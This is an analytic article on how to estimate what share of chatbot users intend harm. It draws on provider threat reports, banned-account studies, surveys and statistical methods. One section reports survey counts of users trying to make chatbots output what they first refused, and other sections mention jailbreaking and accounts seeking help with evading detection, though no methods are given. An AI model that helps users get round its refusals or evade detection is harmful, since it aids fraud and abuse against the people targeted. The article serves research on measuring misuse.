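OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, planned for early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. According to Rijo, the company has promised "relevant data" but hasn't committed to particular measures. A count of referrals would be much more useful next to the number of accounts that reviewers examined. To tell whether a change in the count came from users or from the criteria, readers would also need reviewers to judge a sample of old cases by the current criteria.

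### How investigators choose cases for threat reports

OpenAI's threat reports are collections of case studies. The company began publishing them in early 2024 to help other companies and the public recognise malicious operations. A new kind of scam is therefore more likely to be included than another copy of an old one. Investigators also need enough evidence to give a coherent account, which favours operations that ran for a while and left traces elsewhere. So even the mix of cases is a poor guide to the mix of malicious use. If half the cases were influence campaigns, it wouldn't follow that half of malicious users run them.

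The February 2026 report described a dating scam aimed at Indonesian men. According to *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), a Reuters summary, the operators used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service, then pressed the men who joined to complete tasks that required large payments. OpenAI thinks the scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Other accounts targeted people who had already been defrauded, posing as law firms and impersonating real lawyers and American law enforcement.

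A single cluster of accounts was behind the dating scam. It would round to 0.00% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of accounts, yet every few months it had enough victims to fill a large hall. A tiny share of malicious users therefore does not prove that chatbots do little harm.

Another case in the report concerned a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. A count of malicious intent should include this user, even though a count of harmful use would leave out the refused request. The same user also had ChatGPT edit status reports about a wider network of covert operations. From these reports, OpenAI learned of the wider effort and inferred that Chinese police bodies had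 long devoted a great deal of money and staff to silencing critics. Most of the people involved may never have used ChatGPT.

Carrier Management (2026) describes a small set of accounts, probably from China, whose users asked about Americans, online forums and the locations of federal buildings. They also asked for advice on face-swapping software and wrote emails in English to officials in American states. A tourist could have asked where a federal building was, and the requests look suspicious mainly because they all came from the same accounts, as with the Korean-language accounts in OpenAI's earlier report.

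### The headline about 67% of banned accounts

In June 2026 Anthropic went beyond describing single cases and published an analysis of 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. The news story *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (Jengar, 2026) presented the result as if it covered all the accounts that the company had banned for breaking its rules. If that were true, Anthropic would have banned about a million accounts used for cyberattacks in the second half of 2025 alone.

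Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned. Of these, 560 (67.3%) had used AI to prepare for attacks, for instance by writing malware. The company calls the 832 "just a subset" of the accounts it banned in that period, chosen because it had enough detail about them for a thorough assessment.

| Group | Number of accounts | Share that used AI to prepare attacks |
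|---|---|---|
| All accounts banned from July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | Unknown |
| Accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, March 2025 to March 2026 | Not published | Unknown |
| Accounts from that group with enough detail to study | 832 | 67% |

The headline is also wrong about the 832 accounts. Anthropic had banned all of them for malicious cyber activity, so the share involved in such activity was 100% because of how the accounts were chosen. The 67% is the share that used Claude for one part of the work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the longer version of the analysis, also reports that 84% of the accounts had sought help with avoiding detection and 6.5% with moving through a network they had already broken into. A headline that gave either figure as the share of malicious users would be just as misleading.

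The analysis gives only a minimum for the share of all bans that were for preparing cyberattacks. The 560 accounts equal about 0.04% of the bans in the second half of 2025, but the true share may be much higher because the study left out every account that Anthropic had banned without documenting it in detail.

The method of selection probably affects the 67% too. Guru and colleagues drew on automated safeguards and the work of Anthropic's threat investigators, then summarised each account's activity and matched the summaries with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Someone who spends weeks building malware leaves plenty to summarise, but a couple of bland questions about a company's network may be too little. If malware writers leave fuller records than other attackers, they will be over-represented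 among the 832, and the share among all cyber bans will be lower than 67%.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share with a medium or higher score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, citing more requests for help inside networks the attackers had already entered. But they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The share would also rise if investigators documented fewer minor cases and the same number of serious ones.

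The score is the sum of ratings for the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Guru and colleagues chose addition over the more usual multiplication so that a case would still register when one component was missing. One of their examples is a beginner who experiments with a programming tool and accidentally produces a working attack. His intent is "effectively zero", but the company still wants to know about him. Adding the components makes sense for deciding which cases deserve attention, but a high score doesn't show that the user intended harm.

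The analysis also refers to the 832 accounts as 832 "actors", although one group may run several accounts. Anthropic shared part of the data with the telecommunications company Verizon for its 2026 report on data breaches. Similar figures in the two publications therefore don't independently confirm each other, because they come from largely the same accounts.

### Why the cases give a minimum but no maximum

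One well-documented case is enough to prove that people use chatbots for fraud, and the threat reports contain many. They also show how people organise the fraud, in some cases in groups that divide up the work. A random sample of messages would reveal much less about this.

To get from the number of cases to the number of malicious accounts, one would have to know how many were lost along the way:

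documented cases = malicious accounts × share that the provider catches × share of those that it documents

If Anthropic caught half of all accounts that it would class as malicious cyber users and documented a fifth of the ones it caught, 832 cases would imply about 8,300 such accounts. If it caught 1% and documented a tenth of those, they would imply 832,000. The analysis gives no reason to prefer either result, and either would have to be divided by the number of Claude users to give a prevalence.

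CyberTipline reports and police referrals also can't establish that most users are harmless, only that at least some are dangerous. If someone believed that most users are malicious and that providers catch only a tiny fraction of them, these counts alone wouldn't prove that person wrong.

A provider could estimate some of the malicious use it misses with a method biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose automated safeguards find 600 malicious accounts and investigators, working separately, find 300, including 100 of the same accounts. The safeguards caught a third of the accounts the investigators found. If they catch a third of all malicious accounts, there are about 1,800 in total, of which the two methods together found 800.

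The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, but investigators often begin with accounts that software has flagged. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Neither method is likely to find a fraudster who only asks for polite emails, so the 1,800 would not include him.

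## Surveys and evidence from outside the platforms

Surveys can find misuse that a provider's records may miss. A fraudster who asks a chatbot only for polite emails leaves little evidence in those records, but researchers can ask him what the emails were for without seeing his conversations. A survey can also cover every chatbot and app a person uses, though it relies on people admitting what they did. Evidence of harm, such as fake sexual images found online, doesn't rely on admissions, but it rarely shows how many people were responsible.

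### A British survey about getting round refusals

Grosse and Ebert (2025) screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. They used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and chose a sample that closely matched the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Of these adults, 1,166 (35.7%) used a chatbot at least once a week. The researchers invited this group to a longer survey and analysed 906 responses after removing people who had rushed or failed a check.

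Participants were first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused them an answer or a task. Those who said yes were asked whether they had ever tried to "make your CA output something it intentionally refused to at first" (CA stands for conversational agent). Of these, 114 had tried once and 117 several times. These 231 people are 25% of the 906 participants, or 28% of the 834 whose answers to the first question appear in the results. They are also two thirds of the 351 who remembered a refusal, so trying again seems to be the usual reaction.

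Participants could tick several reasons. Exploring the chatbot's abilities and limits got 129 ticks, fun or entertainment got 121, and obtaining the desired information got 120. Two people wrote in other reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

None of the listed reasons was harmful, so the survey can't show how many of the 231 were malicious. A man looking for his former girlfriend's address could truthfully have ticked "To obtain desired information". The fraudster with his polite emails would probably never have reached the question, because no chatbot had refused him. But the survey shows that if a provider took every attempt to get round a refusal as a sign of malice, it would suspect about a quarter of its weekly users, most of whom say they were curious, amused or looking for information.

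### Surveys about sexual images of real people

Some newer surveys cover behaviour that clearly harms others. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, describes a survey of 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues. They asked, among other things, how often people had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual image" of another adult without permission since turning 18. In the survey, 3.2% said they had used AI to make such images, or had shared or threatened to share AI-made ones.

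The share was 6.1% in the UK, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the US. The three samples were about the same size, so a simple average would be 4.1%. Weighting the countries by population gives the published 3.2%, so the researchers presumably did that.

The most common reasons people gave for making the images were experimenting with the technology and showing off, while those who shared them most commonly said it was for fun or as a joke. However, 22% of the makers and 26% of the sharers said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation. If about a quarter of the 3.2% had that aim, that would be roughly 0.8% of adults. Others wanted money, and some of them may have been blackmailers.

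The remaining cases are harder to classify. Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* describes Australian research in which many participants said that praise from peers for their technical skill was a key motive. A young man who makes a fake nude to impress his friends is malicious only if knowingly disregarding the woman in it counts as intending to hurt her, and a survey can't settle whether it does.

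The 3.2% is also not a share of chatbot users. The denominator includes people who have never used a chatbot, and the numerator includes people who used an undressing app or a custom-built model. The figure also covers respondents' whole adult lives, although the AI tools are recent.

*Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a January 2025 survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17. In that survey, 55.3% said they had made at least one image of themselves with a "nudification" tool, which shows what a person might look like without clothes. Such images may be dangerous to the teenager and are often illegal, but making one isn't an attempt to hurt somebody else.

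The sample is also doubtful. Steel's survey company showed the consent form to 9,098 parents, and 967 agreed. Of the 936 teenagers who then agreed to take part, 264 gave an age outside the study's range, although the company had selected them as teenagers. The 308 who reported making an image are 55.3% of those analysed but 3.4% of the families approached. The true share among all those families could be anywhere between those two figures, or higher.

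Even with a well-drawn sample, a headline figure can mislead if it combines different answers. A police-commissioned survey of 1,700 people in England and Wales found that almost one in six had made a deepfake or would make one in future, according to Turner, a journalist at the technology news site DIGIT. That figure includes humorous and political deepfakes, and people who have never made one but say they would. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* reports from the same survey that about 25% "agreed with or felt neutral about" the acceptability of viewing, sharing, creating or selling sexual deepfakes. Because the 25% includes people who felt neutral, it overstates the share who approve, and it doesn't measure how many have made one.

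### Why people hide wrongdoing, and how a coin can protect them

People may deny wrongdoing because they fear punishment or want to look good, even to a stranger. Jerke, Johann and colleagues list drug use, antisocial behaviour and misconduct among the subjects that survey respondents tend to misreport. This may have happened in a survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, described by The Hechinger Report, in which 60% said they used AI tools but 90% thought the average student did. Either some students concealed their own use or they overestimated everyone else's. People who have used a chatbot for fraud have far more to lose by admitting it than these students did.

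Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, lets people answer sensitive questions without incriminating themselves. In one version, each respondent tosses a coin out of the interviewer's sight, then answers truthfully if it lands heads and says "yes" regardless if it lands tails. The interviewer can't tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission or the result of tails.

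Suppose 1,000 people answer the question "Have you used a chatbot to try to hurt somebody?" About 500 get tails and say yes. If 4% of the other 500 have done it, another 20 say yes, which makes 520 in total. The researcher sees only the 52% and works backwards. With π as the true share:

share answering yes = ½ + ½π

π = 2 × share answering yes − 1 = 2 × 0.52 − 1 = 4%

The method gives people who say yes substantial protection. Only 40 of the 1,000 people have done it, and all 40 say yes whichever way the coin lands, so about 8% of the people who say yes (40 of 520) are guilty. A "no" still proves innocence, which could make a guilty respondent nervous about saying yes. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) describes a more general version in which people with the sensitive trait sometimes answer no as well, so neither answer proves whether a person has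 the trait.

The coin method is less precise than a direct question. Calculating the estimate involves doubling the observed share, which also doubles its random error, and that error is already large because about half the answers come from the coin. With 1,000 people, the 95% margin around the 4% is about 6.2 percentage points either way, compared with 1.2 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. Matching the direct question's precision would take about 26 times as many people, or about 200 times as many if the true share were 0.5%.

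Respondents also have to follow the coin toss. An innocent person who gets tails must say "yes" to something shameful, and some will refuse. If one in 20 of the people who get tails says no instead, the share of yes answers falls from 52% to 49.5%, and the estimate falls from 4% to −1%. The same rate of refusal would matter much less if most people had used a chatbot maliciously. If 60% had used one to try to hurt somebody, 80% would say yes, and the refusals would lower the estimate only to 55%.

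### Hiding the question in a list

In a list experiment, researchers split people at random into two groups. One group gets a list of harmless statements, and the other gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. Everyone reports only *how many* statements are true of them, not which ones. If the first group averages 1.82 and the second averages 1.86, the difference of 0.04 implies that the sensitive statement is true of 4% of people.

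Nguyen and Goto (2024) used this method to study cheating with ChatGPT in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveying 1,386 undergraduates at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. The harmless statements were about things such as top marks and summer courses, and the sensitive one was about having cheated in assignments or tests with ChatGPT. Students whose list left out the sensitive statement said that 1.821 statements applied to them on average, compared with 2.058 for those whose list included it. The difference implies that 23.7% had cheated. When the researchers asked the first group directly, only 9.6% admitted it.

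The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The list estimate has a standard error of 6.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 37%. Estimates for smaller groups can be impossible. The estimate for women in their later years of study was about 33%, 43 points higher than for newly enrolled women, which implies a share of about −10% for the newly enrolled group.

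Students were much more open about plans to cheat in the future. When asked directly, 22.5% said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT, and the list experiment gave almost the same figure, 21.6%. So people don't necessarily hide everything that breaks a rule. Perhaps admitting an intention feels less incriminating than admitting something they have already done.

*How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025) used a similar design and estimated that 22% of UK students had cheated with AI in the 2023/24 academic year. A student for whom all seven statements were true would normally reveal this by answering "7", so the group with seven statements was offered "0 or 7" as a single answer. Students decided for themselves what counted as cheating, and some of the activities they described weren't clearly against the rules.

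*Hidden Topics* (2026) gives two main conditions for a list experiment. Adding the sensitive statement must not change how people answer the others, and people must report their totals truthfully. The paper applies the method to language models, which researchers can question as often as they like, whereas list experiments on people soon require an impractical number of respondents.

| Method | 95% margin with 1,000 people | People needed for a margin of 1 point |
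|---|---|---|
| Direct question, honest answers | 1.2 points | About 1,500 |
| Coin | 6.2 points | About 38,000 |
| List experiment as precise per person as Nguyen and Goto's | About 13 points | About 160,000 |

(The first two rows assume a true share of 4%.)

List experiments also don't correct every kind of wrong answer. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) asked 2,500 Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Of those asked directly, 11.3% said yes. A list experiment gave 14.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the donated chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users showed that 68% had used AI this way at least once.

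About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If those workers had behaved like the donors, at least 43% of the whole sample should have said yes. But the donors had each completed about 1,750 studies during the period, which gave them many chances to use ChatGPT once. Someone may forget a single quick question or not think of it as help, and a list doesn't correct for that, although it does protect people who want to hide something. False flags from the classifier that read the histories would also add up over so many studies. If it wrongly flagged one study in 2,000, that would be enough to mark more than half of all innocent workers.

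None of these three studies asked about harming anyone, and examples of randomised response applied to chatbot misuse are harder to find. Researchers could use either method to ask about fraud or stalking. But a survey large enough to measure a share of 0.5% would be very expensive, and professional criminals may not take surveys.

### From harm to the number of people behind it

Police and banks record reported frauds and the money lost. These figures are a poor guide to chatbot use because victims usually can't tell whether AI wrote the messages that fooled them. Even when AI did write the messages, the number of victims doesn't show how many fraudsters there were, since one small group can defraud hundreds of people, as in the Indonesian dating scam.

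Counts of abusive images have the same problem:

harmful images = people who make them × average number each person makes

Without the average number of images per maker, the total is consistent with almost any number of makers. This also applies to the Grok images on X and to CyberTipline reports. Asking people whether they have been victims doesn't reveal the number of makers either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. One boy may have made pictures of every girl in his class, or several boys may have targeted the same girl. The survey also misses victims who never found out.

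Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, show that some people make far more AI-generated sexual content than others. They studied a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where users post photos of women and ask others to turn them into pornography. In 41 days they identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos of real people. Sixty-one posters who used a name made 4,981 of these (21%), and one of them made 780. Because 91% of all posts on the board were anonymous, the other 19,124 items could have come from a few dozen people or from thousands.

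With producers like these, total harm can rise sharply while the number of malicious users hardly changes. Ten more people as productive as the leading poster would have raised the total by almost a third. Faster software can have the same effect without any new people. One guide shared on the board explained how to cut the time to generate a video on a home computer from 50 minutes to five, enough to let someone make ten times as many videos in the same number of hours.

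Many others on the board wanted the images but didn't make them. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests, three quarters of them for pictures of people who weren't celebrities. They could match only 22.6% of the requests with a result. The requesters may never have opened an AI tool, in which case they would count as people who intend harm but not as malicious AI users.

Incident databases are even further from a count of users, because they depend on what gets reported. The AI Incident Database's *Chatbot users* page includes a photographer in Arkansas whom police accuse of using Grok to make sexual abuse images from pictures of a 10-year-old client. Police reportedly found about 1,700 abuse images and videos on his phone, though the entry doesn't show how many Grok had made. The database lists the case as one incident with four news reports. The same page includes two incidents that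 involved no malice, one in which tourists went looking for a canyon in Peru that AI had invented, and another in which rescuers lifted a teenage hiker off a cliff after he had reportedly followed Claude's directions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces monthly OECD figures showing that reported incidents of AI-generated content causing harm have increased significantly since 2021. More misuse could explain that trend, but so could more users or more journalists interested in AI. Databases like these help identify what kinds of harm occur, but they don't record harmless use, so they can't show what share of use is harmful.

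### Private models and tools built for abuse

Most of the 4chan images seem to have come from software that no large chatbot provider could monitor. Using a commercial detector, Cui and colleagues attributed 42.4% of the fully AI-generated images to the Stable Diffusion family of models and 66.5% of the videos to a model called Wan. Anyone can download these models, run them on a private computer and remove the safety filters, so no provider can ban the user's account or sample the logs. Providers also can't monitor a fraudster who runs an open language model at home.

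People also share add-ons that adapt an image model to a particular person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports almost 35,000 such add-ons for making deepfakes, downloaded just under 15 million times in total since November 2022. Of the more than 2,000 that the researchers examined closely, 96% targeted women. The number of downloads isn't the number of users, since one collector may download hundreds of add-ons and never use most of them. Most of the add-ons were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Civitai forbids users to post explicit images of real people, but *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that the site can't control what they do with an add-on after downloading it.

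Other tools require no technical skill. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) reports more than 200 dedicated "nudify" services. A customer uploads a photo and gets back a fake nude within minutes, sometimes for as little as six cents. Fontana and colleagues cite an analysis of 29 undressing apps, which concluded that the apps' design and marketing encourage people to make such images without consent.

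It is quite plausible that most customers of nudify services cause harm, because the services exist to undress people in photos. It is less certain that most are also malicious. Some upload pictures of themselves, as many of the teenagers Steel studied said they had. In the survey by Umbach and colleagues, only about a quarter of those who made or shared sexual deepfakes said they wanted to ruin somebody's reputation. Most customers may well count as malicious if malice includes knowingly making a sexual image of a person without consent, but perhaps not if it requires a wish to hurt that person.

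Either way, the result wouldn't apply to people who use ChatGPT or Claude. Suppose, for illustration, that 1.2 billion people use the large providers' chatbots and 0.5% of them, or 6 million, are malicious. Another 10 million people use nudify services, and 80% of them, or 8 million, are malicious. The much smaller group then contains more than half of all the malicious users, but malicious users are still only about 1.2% of the two groups combined. The correct figure for "AI users" would be 0.5%, 80% or 1.2%, depending on whether the term refers to the first group, the second or both.

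People also move between these groups. If a provider bans a million malicious users and they all switch to models on their own computers, the malicious share of the provider's users falls, but the number of people using AI to cause harm stays the same.

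## Testing the claim that most users are malicious

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of chatbot users who intend harm. The lack of a study finding a malicious majority isn't enough to refute the claim, because people who believe it can explain why studies would miss one. Fraudsters ask for polite emails that look like everyone else's. Classifiers miss some of the requests that do reveal harmful intent, and usage studies leave out banned accounts and deleted chats. The companies that could settle the question might lose customers if they published a high figure. If these explanations are right, published figures would be low whether malicious users made up 1% of the total or 60%.

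Each of these premises is at least partly true, but they only explain why evidence of a malicious majority might be missing. They would explain missing evidence of a 3% or 90% share equally well. To show that most users are malicious, someone would have to estimate how much malicious use goes uncounted for each of these reasons.

### What a majority would involve

If just over half of users each sent one malicious message a year, those messages would be about 0.04% of ChatGPT's traffic, too little for any published study to rule out. If just over half of users instead wanted a chatbot mainly for harm, most of their messages would be malicious. Assuming they write as much as other users, more than a quarter of all messages would then be malicious, or at least 4.5 billion a week at the volume of July 2025.

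The 0.04% could easily go undetected if users hid their intent. A quarter of all traffic would be much harder to hide, though not impossible, since the scam centre that OpenAI investigated also used ChatGPT for work schedules and dormitory lists. But a request that harmless users are just as likely to send gives no reason to change an estimate of the malicious share, whether that estimate starts at 1% or 60%.

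A malicious majority would also have to include many ordinary people. If most of the weekly users Grosse and Ebert found in Britain were malicious, more than one in six adults there would be malicious users.

This makes a majority easier to test for than a small minority. A coin-toss survey of 1,000 users is far too imprecise to measure a share of 0.5%, but it could easily distinguish 5% from 60%. Professional criminals may avoid surveys, but there are too few of them to make up one adult in six.

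### How many malicious users would have to escape

Let *M* be the true share of users who are malicious, *Se* the share of malicious users whom a provider correctly identifies, and *p* the share of all users whom it correctly identifies as malicious. Then:

p = Se × M, so M = p ÷ Se

*M* is above 50% only if *Se* is below 2*p*. If a provider has correctly identified 1% of its users as malicious, most of its users can be malicious only if it has caught fewer than 2% of those who are. The values of *p* in the table are illustrative.

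| Users correctly identified as malicious (p) | Malicious users who must have escaped for a majority | True share if the provider catches one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | More than 99.8% | 0.5% |
| 1% | More than 98% | 5% |
| 5% | More than 90% | 25% |

The calculation assumes that *p*, *Se* and *M* refer to the same population, period and definition of malice, and that the provider counts people rather than accounts.

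*p* gets smaller when a provider stops looking for malicious users, so a smaller *p* in the table doesn't by itself make a malicious majority less believable. A company that never investigated anybody would have a *p* of zero, whatever its true share. An escape rate of 98% is strong evidence against a majority only if there's a separate reason to think that detection works better than that.

There is little public evidence of how well providers detect malicious users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists as future work efficient ways to identify risky users with few false positives. Classifiers can catch most harmful text in tests, but those tests use conversations in which a reader can recognise the harm. A provider could better estimate its detection rate by paying people to behave like fraudsters and stalkers on ordinary accounts. If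 its systems caught 300 of 1,000 such testers, and *p* was 1%, the true share would be about 3.3%. However, the testers would have to be as careful as real offenders, and nobody knows exactly how careful real offenders are.

Hidden intent lowers the average detection rate. Suppose a provider catches half of the malicious users whose requests reveal their intent and none of the others. If *p* is 1%, these recognisable users make up 2% of all users. For most users to be malicious, the unrecognisable ones would have to make up more than 48% of all users, or more than 24 for every recognisable one. This ratio is more useful than a 98% escape rate because one can ask whether unrecognisable malicious users outnumber recognisable ones by that much.

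False flags make malicious users look more numerous. If a provider flags 1% of users and only 29% of the flags are correct, as in the earlier example of a classifier with 99% specificity, *p* is 0.29%, and malicious users can be a majority only if more than 99.4% of them escaped detection. If the provider detects one in five malicious users, the true share is about 1.5%, but an analyst who took every flag as correct would estimate 5%. There's no reason to expect this error to cancel the undercount caused by hidden intent.

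### Missing users and company incentives

The bounds for excluded users show that a study could miss a malicious majority only if it left out about half of all users or more, and nearly all of those left out were malicious. But people who intend harm may have moved to places that the big providers don't study, including models they run on their own computers.

WildChat, a free chatbot service whose users agreed to have their conversations published, may have drawn more malicious use than ordinary chatbots do. *Trust No Bot* (2024) raises the possibility that people used it to hide their activity or avoid a ban by OpenAI, which would tilt the data towards erotic stories and jailbreaking. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) had a language model classify 573,453 English WildChat conversations. About 17% contained a message that one of two safety tools had flagged as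 toxic, and 71% of those flagged conversations involved requests for fiction. Flagged conversations that weren't fiction made up 4.7% of the total.

Some of the fiction may have been about real people, and some malicious requests would never be flagged, so 4.7% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for malicious use. Still, the flagged content came mostly from storytelling, even on a service that may have attracted people with something to hide.

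Gupta and colleagues also doubt that the companies are candid about how people use their products. They note that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic content, despite plenty of evidence that people use chatbots for it. They also see little financial reason for the companies to be forthright. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays a WIRED report that OpenAI had become "more guarded" about publishing unfavourable economic research, such as data on jobs that AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly left over the issue, including Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote *How People Use ChatGPT*. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on the same WIRED story, says that when OpenAI's former head of policy research left in October 2024, he complained of limits on what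 he could publish.

These accounts are a good reason to distrust a provider's silence. But they concern research on jobs and policy, and a motive to hide bad news doesn't show how bad the news is. A company with 2% malicious users would have much the same motive as one with 60%. Providers also benefit from looking vigilant, which may be why they publish ban totals and threat reports. And Anthropic told investors how much of its revenue came from customers it had caught breaking its rules, which a company that always hid unflattering numbers wouldn't have done.

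### A small share can do a great deal of harm

Even a tiny share of malicious users can be worrying when a chatbot has so many users. If 0.01% of a billion users are malicious, that is 100,000 people. By December, OpenAI was reporting more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. The same percentage would then be more than 120,000 people.

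Even the number of people is only part of the calculation:

total extra harm = malicious users × harmful acts per user × average extra harm per act

The table shows three invented groups among a billion users and the money each group takes from its victims in a year.

| Group | Share of users | Frauds per person | Loss per fraud | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million people who cheat somebody once | 0.5% | 1 | $20 | $100 million |
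| 100,000 part-time fraudsters | 0.01% | 10 | $500 | $500 million |
| 1,000 professionals | 0.0001% | 200 | $10,000 | $2 billion |

The professionals do twenty times as much damage in total as the occasional cheats, who outnumber them 5,000 to one. Banning all 5 million occasional cheats would remove almost every malicious user but prevent less than 4% of the losses.

The word "extra" in the formula matters because some of these frauds would have happened without a chatbot. Anthropic tells Claude to consider this when deciding whether to help, along with how severe and reversible the harm would be and how many people it would affect. A fraudster who saves ten minutes on an email he could have written himself adds little to the total, while one who can now write to victims in six languages may add a lot.

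Averages are unhelpful when a single act could do more harm than all the others combined. One person who got real help with a biological weapon would be 0.0000001% of a billion users, but could do more harm than everyone in the table.

Total harm can also rise while the share of malicious users falls. If 0.10% of 700 million users are malicious, there are 700,000 of them. If the share drops to 0.07% while the number of users grows to 1.2 billion, there are 840,000. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a similar pattern in chatbots' answers to people who may be suicidal. According to the paper, each exposure has become less harmful, but total harm is increasing because more people are exposed.

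A large count can mislead as badly as a small percentage. In 2017 Facebook reported that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. The University of Pennsylvania's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online* reports that those posts were about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their Facebook news feeds. Someone who heard only the first number might think that Russian propaganda had filled the site, but the small percentage is no reason to dismiss the posts without asking how they affected the people who read them. A report of chatbot misuse should give both the share and the count, with some indication of how much damage each person did.

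### Why a majority can seem plausible

People make a similar mistake about social media. For *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, published in PNAS Nexus, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,090 American adults in three studies. Participants read a description of earlier research on Reddit and guessed what share of active accounts it had found to have posted at least one severely toxic comment in 18 months. The average guess across the studies was 41.5%, while the research had found 3.1%. Participants in one study also guessed that 46.8% of Facebook users had shared false news, while the research described to them had found 8.5%.

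The participants seem to have understood what counted as toxic. In the second study, 185 people sorted 20 real comments and were good at identifying the ones the classifier had marked as toxic, yet all but eight of them overestimated how many accounts posted such comments.

The size of the error depends on the threshold for counting a comment as severely toxic. The classifier, Google's Perspective, gives each comment a score from 0 to 1, which the researchers interpret as the share of people who would find it severely toxic. The original research counted only comments that scored at least 0.9. Lee and colleagues used lower thresholds to recalculate the share of accounts that posted such comments.

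| Minimum score | Accounts with at least one such comment | Gap from the average guess, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.1% | 38.4 |
| 0.8 | 13.9% | 27.6 |
| 0.7 | 20.6% | 20.9 |
| 0.6 | 29.4% | 12.1 |
| 0.5 | 33.1% | 8.4 |

Participants guessed too high even by the loosest standard, so the finding survives. The claim that they were wrong by a factor of 13 holds only for the strictest one. (They might also have guessed higher if the researchers had described a looser standard to them.)

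A few of the published figures don't match, but the discrepancies don't change the result. The paper's summary gives the average guess for Reddit as 43%. It also gives the share of users who produce most harmful content as 3–7%, although the paper's Facebook figure is 8.5%. Judging by the account totals printed beside the percentages, 3.1% should be nearer 2.8%, and 29.4% nearer 28.4%.

The Reddit data suggests how a small group can seem much larger than it is. According to *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022), the 3.1% of accounts that posted anything toxic wrote a third of all comments on the site. Most of their comments were harmless, and only 0.8% of all Reddit comments were toxic, but 55.2% of accounts took part in a thread that contained a toxic comment. Participants in the first survey were nearly right about how much these accounts wrote, guessing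 38% of all content, but they greatly overestimated how many people were responsible for it.

Lee and colleagues suggest other causes too. People remember bad behaviour better than good, and algorithms and news coverage make bad behaviour more prominent. People also tend to overestimate small groups of every kind, perhaps because they give answers nearer the middle when they are unsure of a percentage. A person with no idea how many chatbot users are malicious might say 30% or 40% for that reason alone.

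The comparison with chatbots holds only in part, because Reddit users read one another's comments, whereas chatbot users almost never see what other people ask. The many sexualised images that Grok posted on X were an exception. Most people's impressions must come from news of scams and attacks, screenshots of jailbreaks, and headlines such as the one about 67% of banned accounts. All of these leave out ordinary requests, such as questions about pasta. They very likely push people's guesses upwards, but the surveys in the PNAS Nexus paper didn't cover chatbots.

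In a random sample of chatbot conversations, heavy users can make an interest look far more common than it is. Gupta and colleagues found that 2% of the people who asked for fiction in WildChat accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Fiction made up 34% of English conversations, but only 7.1% when the researchers counted one conversation per user. The pattern may be weaker elsewhere, because WildChat seems to have an unusual number of heavy users. The researchers also had to guess which internet addresses belonged to the same person.

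The more important difference is that Reddit's comments are public, so researchers could check the guesses against a count. There's no such count of malicious chatbot users. The survey results help explain how people could believe in a malicious majority if there weren't one, but they aren't evidence that the belief is false, because people who tend to overestimate can still be right occasionally.

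### Questions to ask about a published percentage

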